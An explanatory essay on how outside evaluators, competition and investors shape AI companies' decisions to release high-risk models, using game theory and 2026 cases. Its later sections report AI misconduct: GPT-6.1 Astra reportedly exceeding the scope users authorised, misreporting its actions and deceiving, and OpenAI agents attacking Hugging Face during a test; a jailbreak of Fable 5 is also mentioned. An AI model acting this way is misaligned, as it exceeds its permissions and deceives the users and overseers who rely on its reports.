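# Does Outside Participation Improve Company Decisions to Release High-Risk AI?

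## What does a company decide when it releases a high-risk AI system, and who are the outsiders?

A release decision is a company's choice to make an AI system available, restrict who may use it, delay it or withhold it. The choice includes use inside the company, which can begin weeks before the company announces anything. Such decisions matter to the public when the system is high-risk, meaning that its failure or misuse could seriously harm people outside the company. (The European Union's AI Act gives "high-risk" a narrower legal sense.)

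Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, use nearly the same rough figures to describe severe harm. OpenAI's examples, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The framework lists four routes to harm on that scale: cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation of the public, and loss of human control over the model. These companies mostly judge for themselves whether a system is safe enough to release. People disagree about whether outsiders should take part in that judgement, and about whether their participation improves the decisions.

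### One release, from training to the public

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives a fairly full account of one release decision. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards. Mythos Preview is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, and it can also write and run software.

Anthropic's staff began testing the model during training. They evaluated several snapshots, including a "helpful-only" version that showed what the model would do without safeguards. Early results suggested a large jump in ability. Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own computer systems, so for the first time it set aside 24 hours for an internal review of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) before staff began to use it widely. The model passed, and internal use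 began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April.

Specialists also assessed the model against the company's safety framework. Such a framework is a company's published rules on which tests and safeguards must come before it trains a model further or releases it. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. One question under that policy is whether a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic ran automated tests and asked experts to try to get dangerous help from the model, known as red teaming. Outside groups, including government organisations, ran their own tests, and Anthropic writes that it used their results in its risk assessment. The company concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, but acknowledged that this conclusion was uncertain. The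 model had reached the ceiling of many objectively scored tests, so the assessors relied on noisy trends and the impressions of staff.

Anthropic then applied classifiers, separate programs that monitor exchanges in real time and block dangerous ones, to guard against weapons-related misuse. The specialists wrote up their findings, colleagues commented, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination of risk. OpenAI's process is similar. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Directors are a weaker check than they appear on paper because, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board*, many of them work part-time and rely on what management tells them.

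Anthropic still had to decide how to release Mythos Preview. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, which is useful both to people who repair software and to people who attack it. Anthropic gave access only to a small number of partner organisations, for defensive security work, and says in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. The company therefore made the most consequential part of the decision at its own discretion, and nobody could have predicted it from its rules.

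General release came with a later model, which Anthropic put out in two configurations in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for anyone and had safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 had those safeguards lifted and was for a few trusted partners. So a company usually has to decide who gets which version of a model and what the safeguards will stop them from doing, rather than only whether to release it.

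Safety frameworks can restrict a release more than Anthropic's did in April. OpenAI's rules forbid it to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, they also require safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach "Critical", for its ability to find and exploit security flaws, and that the model needed stronger safeguards for release. But OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran the assessment and decided what counted as sufficient risk reduction.

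### Who counts as an outsider

People with a claim on such a decision are usually called "stakeholders". *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) uses a definition from an engineering standard, under which a stakeholder is any person or organisation with a right, share, claim or interest in a system. The paper separates internal stakeholders, such as engineers, lawyers and managers, from external ones. In a release decision, an outside stakeholder is a person or body that is affected by the release, or speaks for those affected, and neither works for the company nor owns it.

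Outsiders include several kinds of people, who want different things. Companies already have commercial reasons to listen to one group, their users. A model can also harm people who have never used it. If a criminal uses one to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients are affected, even though the hospital may never have been a customer. Workers in other firms count as outsiders when a model changes or replaces their jobs. The company's own employees do not, even if they strongly object to a launch. The contract workers whom Anthropic hires through outside platforms to rate and attack its models are hard to classify. Civil society groups, such as charities and consumer organisations, speak for people who would otherwise have no way to take part.

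An independent expert can find out whether a safeguard breaks under attack, but has no special authority to say how much risk the hospital's patients should bear. A public body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the US Department of Commerce, can claim to act for those patients and may also have legal powers.

Investors would qualify as stakeholders under the engineering standard, since they own a share of the company. They need separate treatment because they profit from a successful release, while much of the damage from a bad one is external harm, meaning harm to people other than the company and its owners. Investors can also already influence the company through ownership and funding. If that influence counted as outside participation, every AI company would have plenty of it, and there would be no point in asking whether outsiders improve decisions.

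### How much power outsiders can have

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, writing about city planning, ranked the ways officials involve citizens on a ladder with eight rungs, which *The Right to AI* (2025) summarises for AI. On the lowest rungs, organisers merely "educate" or "cure" participants. The middle rungs are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein considered tokenism. At the top, citizens share or hold control. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports on the middle rungs because none of them creates an enforceable right to influence anything.

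For release decisions, six forms of participation cover most of what companies do or could do. They run from least formal power to most.

1. Being informed. The company publishes an account of what it has decided, as Anthropic did with the Mythos Preview system card.
2. Consultation. The company asks outsiders for their views and has no duty to follow them. Anthropic, as it reports in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), consulted external experts on the final test results for Claude Opus 4 before its own executives settled the safeguards.
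3. An advisory council. A standing group of outsiders makes recommendations but cannot block anything. OpenAI's plan for a "Frontier Risk Council" of experienced cyber defenders, which Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported for Bloomberg, is of this type.
4. External evaluation. An outside organisation tests the model or reviews the company's argument that it is safe. In November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced that four such organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work on site, under protocols covering disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.
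5. A seat with a vote. Outsiders help to make the decision itself. The nearest example in Schuett and colleagues' survey of ethics boards is Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, though not about releasing AI models.
6. A veto. Outsiders can stop a release whatever the company thinks. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company, with no other quick way to comply, switched both models off for every customer.

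The last two forms give outsiders binding power, the legal or contractual ability to stop, delay or set conditions on a release. The ranking reflects only formal power. An evaluator with no vote who finds a serious flaw the week before launch may have more influence than a voting member who is always outvoted. Influence also depends heavily on details that the name of the arrangement does not reveal. *The urban right to AI* argues that consultation in planning falls short when the organiser still sets the agenda, controls the data and chooses the criteria. An AI evaluator is similarly constrained when it may test only what the company offers, for as long as the company allows.

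A higher place on the scale is not automatically better, either. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) uses a similar scale, from consulting people to giving them ownership, but cautions that it does not mean to present ownership as the right goal for every project. Outsiders can be wrong, and their mistakes do more harm when they hold a veto than when they only give advice.

### Influence, improvement and the decision nobody saw

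If outsiders took part in a release decision, did the people deciding hear what they said? If so, did it change the decision? And was the changed decision better, by a standard that does not depend on the outcome the observer wanted?

If the answer to the second question is yes, the outsiders had influence, meaning that the company made a different decision than it would have made without their input. Influence is an improvement only if it makes the decision better when the effects on everyone are counted, including people who lose something because of caution. For example, keeping Mythos Preview from the public kept it from criminals, but also from every software maintainer who was not on the partner list.

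The condition about standards is needed because observers have preferences. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast will count each delay as a success for participation, while someone waiting to build a product on the model will count it as a failure. A fairer standard is one both sides could accept before they know the result. It could be whether the outsiders found a flaw that others could confirm, or whether judges who cannot tell which decisions had outside input rate those decisions higher. The outcome alone is a poor guide, because if a company releases a model with a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, nothing goes wrong nineteen times out of twenty and the decision looks sound.

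The June order shows that outsiders can influence a company's decision without clearly improving it. The order certainly had influence, since Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) makes plain that the company disagreed and would have kept the models running. It is less clear that the order improved anything. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, and replied that the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws that rival models could find too. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government's letter gave no specific reasons to weigh against its account. The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed in the meantime.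 Hundreds of millions of people lost a product for two and a half weeks, which may have been justified if the company closed a real gap but brought no benefit if it changed nothing of substance.

A veto leaves a trace, but the influence of milder forms of participation is hard to establish because nobody can observe what the same company would have decided about the same model without the outsiders. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that external evaluators' input "contributes" to its risk determinations and launch decisions. By the company's own account, then, the input reaches the people who decide, but this doesn't establish whether any launch would have gone differently without it. Outsiders can appear influential when they recommend what the company already planned. They can also have influence that nobody sees, as when a company drops a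 risky feature because it expects the evaluators to object.

Comparing releases that had outside input with releases that did not can be misleading, because companies choose whom to ask and when. Under OpenAI's governance framework, the company "may" seek input from external experts and other stakeholders, for example to stress-test safeguards for models near a new risk tier. If the most dangerous models get the most outside scrutiny, scrutiny will appear to be linked to worse outcomes. The bias can also run the other way, since a careful company may both invite more outsiders and make better decisions for reasons unrelated to their input.

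Companies also choose what to publish. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed twelve people, nine of them practitioners at commercial AI labs, about involving the public in their work. They found that participation gave members of the public no decision-making power, and that the labs had no incentive to be open about using it. The interviews date from the months around ChatGPT's launch, and companies have since published far more about their testing. But companies still decide which disagreements with outsiders to publish, and researchers cannot count recommendations that were rejected in private.

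## How does competition affect the decision to release?

When a company holds a model back for another month of testing, its rivals can use that month to release theirs. An early release wins customers, and some of them stay. Careful companies can therefore end up releasing early even if they would all prefer that everyone waited. A game with invented numbers shows how this happens.

### A game between two companies

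Two companies have finished models of about equal ability. Each can release its model now or test it for longer. The company that releases first earns 100 (say, millions of dollars) and the other earns 40. If they release at the same time, each earns 70. A model has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident if the company tests it for longer, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. An accident costs the company 150 in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, and costs other people 2,000.

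A company's expected profit is its earnings minus 150 times the chance of an accident. The amount subtracted is 3 for a tested model and 15 for an untested one.

| | Rival tests longer | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests longer | 70 − 3 = 67 | 40 − 3 = 37 |
| Company releases now | 100 − 15 = 85 | 70 − 15 = 55 |

If the rival tests, the company makes 85 by releasing now and 67 by testing. If the rival releases now, the company makes 55 by releasing now and 37 by testing. Releasing now earns the company 18 more either way, so it doesn't need to guess what the rival will do. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both release now and make 55 each, although they would have made 67 each if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Better information about the risk wouldn't help, since both companies already know the odds.

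The table leaves out the 2,000 because it falls on people outside the two companies. The expected harm to outsiders is 200 from an untested model and 40 from a tested one. By racing, the companies lose 24 in total and cause outsiders an extra 320 in expected harm. The game ignores what users gain from getting the models sooner, but that gain would have to exceed the combined loss of 344 for racing to be beneficial overall.

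The companies' choice depends on how much of the damage they bear. Testing costs a company 30 in earnings and cuts the chance of an accident by eight percentage points, so testing pays off if an accident would cost the company more than 375. An accident already costs it 150. If courts or insurers made it bear another 225, about 11% of the harm to other people, it would test regardless of what its rival did. It would also test if testing brought it a reward worth more than 18, or if releasing first mattered much less. Outsiders might be able to change any of these numbers.

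Real companies also compete more than once. Suppose each company can see whether the other tested in each round, and threatens to stop testing for good if the other skips it. A company that skips testing then gains an extra 18 once and loses 12 in every later round. Both companies will keep testing as long as they value the next round at 60% or more of the present one. But this only works if each company can tell how thoroughly its rival has tested and expects the contest to continue. The threat won't deter a company that believes the next model will decide the contest, because it expects no later rounds in which to lose anything.

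### The race to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a number µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

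Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". The teams don't mind who wins when e = 0, and regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e = 1. µ measures how much skill matters. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on precautions, and when it is close to 0, the teams take no precautions.

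Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety, s, by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. However, each of n equal teams already had a 1/n chance of winning, and a team that would have won anyway has only made its own AI more dangerous, so it loses ε/n on average. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, they choose complete safety.

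If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble and strong ones take care. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin over the runner-up matters. The leader sets its safety at that margin divided by e, again up to 1, which is just low enough that the runner-up doesn't find it worth undercutting. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

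| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk of disaster in every case. Adding teams usually raises it too, but lowers it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks with safety, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

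In the model, the race is safest when no team knows anything about capability. It is more dangerous when each team knows its own capability, and usually more dangerous still when each also knows its rivals', though not when both µ and enmity are low. AI companies publish test scores with each release, so they know a good deal about how close the race is. The result gives no reason to keep safety findings secret, because it concerns only knowledge of capability, and the teams in the model never observe one another's precautions.

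The two companies risk losses that would fall mostly on other people. In the precipice model, a disaster ruins everyone, including the winner, but teams still take the risk if they dislike losing the race enough.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. Real teams would dislike some rivals more than others, would have only a rough idea of anyone's capability, and would adjust their precautions step by step instead of going straight to the equilibrium. The model has bigger problems when applied to product releases. It assumes the first team to finish takes everything, whereas several AI companies sell competing models and overtake one another repeatedly. It also assumes that safety only slows a team down, although a system that ignores its instructions is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, and it includes no regulator. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that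 teams could merge, build trust or agree to depart from the equilibrium, but their formulas include none of these options. Nobody can measure µ or e for the AI industry, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model is useful mainly for working out which changes would make a race more dangerous, and why.

### What people did in 43 simulated races

Both games assume that companies respond to the incentives as calculated. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what people did when they played AI companies. The game, Intelligence Rising, usually has four teams: two governments and two technology firms. In each turn the teams direct their research and take political actions, in secret if they wish. The paper covers 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. At least 39 included players who worked in, or were training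 for, AI development or governance.

The teams playing firms put a lot of effort into persuading governments that AI safety mattered, but often neglected it in their own research. Those closest to the most advanced AI in the game tended to ignore safety until the very end, or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option to delay, but no team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern. In some games the players agreed to pause before anyone had such a system, and those games often went better.

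These are weak data. They are the recollections of three facilitators who helped create the game and co-wrote the paper. Facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also compared notes over the years, so their memories are not independent. There is no count to support "often". The designers built the game so that firms would race ahead unless governments stopped them, and the facilitators decided on the spot what followed from the players' actions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations.

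The claim that no team delayed is easier to believe than the claims about what firms often did, because a facilitator would probably remember a team that stopped at the last step. But the choice usually came at the end of the game, when releasing could not hurt a team in later rounds and no real customers or lives were at risk. Every game also had rivals, so there is no comparison to show whether competition caused the releases. Players who had spent an afternoon building an advanced AI may have just wanted to see what it would do.

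### Promises that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written exceptions for competition into their safety policies. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar exception in a footnote. If a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its contribution to the total risk would then be small. It would also acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

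Whether that reasoning holds depends on the kind of harm. If one company has already released a model that helps people make a biological weapon, a second such model adds little harm because a criminal can already use the first. If the harm comes from a model's own behavior, a second unsafe model causes more accidents. In the two-company game, an untested release adds 160 to the expected harm to others even when the rival has already released.

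A conditional promise such as "We will test as long as you do" can still be useful, because it keeps both companies testing when the game repeats and each can check on the other. But under these clauses the company that wants to relax its safeguards also judges whether its rival's are good enough. If every company has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Since 2023 its policy had committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on an essay of the same name, quotes a news report of the company's argument that one lab's pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the missing wider deliberation.

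In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley illustrates a version of this argument with numbers. Suppose a company thinks that powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if it builds the technology quickly itself, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. By its own estimates, stopping alone would make the world less safe. But every company can believe this about itself. If they all do, each has a reason to fear the others' success, which the precipice model calls enmity, and the race becomes more dangerous.

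In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He proposes that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the two-company game, such an agreement would move the companies from 55 each to 67 each. Amodei notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support. Competition law is the likely obstacle, since an agreement among rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

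### When companies held back anyway

Competition does not settle every release decision, since two companies chose on their own to wait in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had fallen short on safety. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within the scope that users had authorised and at reporting what it had done.

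OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence of restraint. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model promised to be a major improvement at working without human help. OpenAI also seemed to be behind its competitors when it cancelled the model. Eleven days earlier, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had described Anthropic as winning the AI race and beating OpenAI at its own game.

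But OpenAI had less to lose by waiting than a company in the two-company game. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models, Sol and Luna, the week before, so it still had new products to sell. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The flaws would also have hurt paying customers, who don't want software that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. And that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Another incident so soon afterwards could have harmed the company far more than the first. These circumstances suggest that OpenAI may have stood to lose enough from an accident to make testing worthwhile, even with rivals close by.

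Anthropic delayed an earlier stage, pretraining, which is the first and largest stage of training. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files needed to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety-related projects, while its existing models stayed on sale.

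Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. This is a release decision too, because it determines when the company starts using a model internally.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much these steps would delay AI progress. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are the middle values of very wide ranges.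 The group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it has a reason to find short delays inadequate.

A six-week delay achieves little if the aim is to postpone danger and it does so by only two or three days. But Amodei's stated aim was to protect and align the next model better, which a forecast of when capabilities arrive cannot measure. Six weeks of security work could be very valuable if it prevented thieves from stealing the model's weights.

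Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had reached a natural gap between training runs and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. A reply argued that someone inside would expose a fake pause, which may be right but is a guess.

The precipice model offers another explanation. It predicts that when all developers know each other's capabilities, the leader takes more care the further ahead it is. Anthropic may have been able to take six weeks because it was in front, and OpenAI had also just lost time. When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Karpf pointed to Anthropic's position and added that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. If this explanation is right, the restraint would shrink as rivals caught up.

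Amodei thinks competition can also encourage restraint, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. In the two-company game, such a reward for testing would change the choice if it were worth more than 18. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that competition can work this way but doubts that it is enough. By staying in front to set an example, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build faster, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. He adds that the company sometimes does the right thing when it is to its own disadvantage, and sometimes doesn't.

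Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Both companies that held back in the autumn had other models to sell while they waited, and the flaws that OpenAI found would have hurt its own customers. A company would find it much harder to hold back its only competitive product because of a danger almost entirely to people it had no dealings with.

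## What do investors push AI companies to do?

How long an AI company can hold back a model depends partly on its investors. They pay for staff and computers while nothing new is on sale, and they profit when a release succeeds, so many of them want an early release. But a bad release can also cost them a great deal of money, and that risk gives them a reason to press for caution.

### How investors reach the decision

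Funding probably matters most at a company that spends more than it earns, because it has to keep raising money. Investors pay more for its shares when sales are growing. They can encourage a release without mentioning any particular model, because managers know they will get better terms if they launch a successful product before the next fundraising round.

Investors in private companies often have board seats too, where they can question a delay or vote to replace the chief executive. They can also have influence without a seat. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had no vote on its board when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and Altman was back at OpenAI within five days.

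Executives and employees are also investors if the company pays them partly in shares. They lose money if a delayed release or a scandal lowers the share price. A planned stock market listing gives them another reason to show strong growth, since growth raises the price new shareholders will pay.

Once a company is publicly listed, its shareholders can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. They can also sue, usually after the share price has fallen. By then the company has already released the AI, so lawsuits affect release decisions only because directors fear future ones.

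### What directors owe their shareholders

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe it and its shareholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests before their own. They don't have to maximise this quarter's profit. Under the "business judgment rule", courts will not second-guess directors who were properly informed, had no conflict of interest and acted in good faith. Directors can therefore delay a release on the grounds that an accident would hurt the company in the long run. Their legal position is weaker if they admit that the delay will leave shareholders permanently poorer and that they chose it to protect people outside the company.

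OpenAI and Anthropic have largely removed that difficulty by becoming public benefit corporations. The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

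But outsiders cannot enforce this balance. Delaware lets only shareholders sue over it, and at a listed company they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Patients whom an AI-assisted attack on a hospital had injured might sue for the injury, but they could not sue the directors for failing to weigh their interests. The legal form allows directors to be careful at shareholders' expense and rarely forces them to be. (Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust with a role in choosing its directors.)

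Shareholders can sue directors who neglect safety if the neglect hurts the company. In 2021 a Delaware judge let Boeing's shareholders sue its directors for failing to oversee the safety of the 737 MAX, after two crashes killed 346 people. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The passengers' families had to bring separate claims.

### Earnings forecasts and injured workers

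The best-known evidence that financial expectations affect safety comes from ordinary workplaces. Investors can punish a listed company for narrowly missing stock market analysts' profit forecasts. EBay's share price fell 22% when the company missed one quarter's forecast by one cent. Caskey and Ozel tested whether workers are injured more often at American companies under this pressure in *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017).

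The researchers matched companies' accounts with injury records that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration collects from individual workplaces. They then compared companies that had met or just beaten the forecast with those that had missed it or beaten it comfortably, because a company that only just meets its forecast is more likely to have strained to do so.

Injury rates were about 12% higher in companies that had only just met their earnings forecasts, according to the researchers' own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Another of their articles, reposted by MEC&F Expert Engineers as *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), reports that about one employee in 24 was injured in these companies, against one in 27 elsewhere. That is roughly 46 more injured people per 10,000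 employees. Among the companies that just met their forecasts, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight, and where each employee produced more.

Caskey and Ozel found an association, and their design rules out only some other explanations. If financial trouble alone caused the injuries, companies that missed their forecasts should also have had high injury rates, and they did not. But a late rush of orders could both lift a company to its target and tire out its workers, without any pressure from investors. The association was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and among companies with many government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. A weaker association where injuries are more expensive to the company fits the idea that managers trade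 safety against profit, but it doesn't prove it, because such companies differ in other ways as well.

The trade-off could be worse for AI, because an injured employee costs the employer money, while a stranger harmed by an AI system may never be able to make its developer pay. On the other hand, Caskey and Ozel studied the results of many small choices, such as working faster or skipping a training session, whereas a major AI release is a single decision that specialists and executives review. If financial pressure reduces safety at an AI company, it may do so well before that review, by leaving testers with less time and fewer people. Executives could then approve a release in good faith based on tests that were too short.

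### OpenAI needs growth, and Anthropic has cash

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September, Sam Altman called a 2026 listing "ill-advised" (Duprey, 2026, *IPO Delayed*).

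OpenAI's growth then stalled. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company's annualised revenue, a projection of a year's sales from recent ones, was $50 billion at the end of November. This was about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than the company had hoped for. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target. In December, PYMNTS (2026) reported in *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* that the company wanted its employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of attracting more users.

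Landymore attributes the stall in growth largely to customers' disappointment with GPT-6.2. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra may also have cost OpenAI some sales. OpenAI was already preparing to go public when it cancelled Astra, so the prospect of a listing did not prevent it from holding back a model. But growth had not yet stalled. Its managers now have less money to spare and need to persuade investors, so they would probably find a similar cancellation harder.

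Anthropic is in a much stronger position. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the share prospectus that the company published in October. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. It also took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. It can therefore delay a model without asking anyone for money. But it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times the cash it held. It can meet those commitments only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors put in much more.

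In November, Anthropic (2026) raised $81 billion by offering 980 million shares at $83 each. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), this was the largest initial public offering on record. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Landymore gives, the offering covered only about 5% of the company. The new shareholders cannot outvote the founders, and Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share. Shareholders can still sell, however, and a falling share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and give staff less reason to stay.

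### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic's prospectus has 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also warned that its models might hide their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

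Companies warn investors about risks partly to protect themselves, because investors who were warned about a risk cannot easily claim later that the company hid it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

The warnings could still make it easier for Anthropic to be careful. The company told investors that its safety measures might slow it down against competitors and reduce its revenue growth. It gave the example of delaying a new model's pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights from theft, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported. Anyone who bought shares after that would have trouble arguing that a similar delay came as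 a surprise.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus less generously. In his view, Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company, so it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. It presented slowing development as something for the whole industry to do together. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it could use AI to build better AI faster. That gives shareholders a reason to object if Anthropic ever holds back from this research, which many safety experts fear most.

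### Shareholders vote against AI proposals

Shareholders of the large listed technology companies have had several chances to ask for more caution. Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* counted eight proposals about AI at Alphabet, Meta, IBM and Walmart. The IBM proposal got 2.4% of the vote. Barchart reported that all ten shareholder proposals at Meta, including one on how the company uses data for AI, lost by wide margins. Alphabet's shareholders also rejected all ten shareholder proposals on their ballot.

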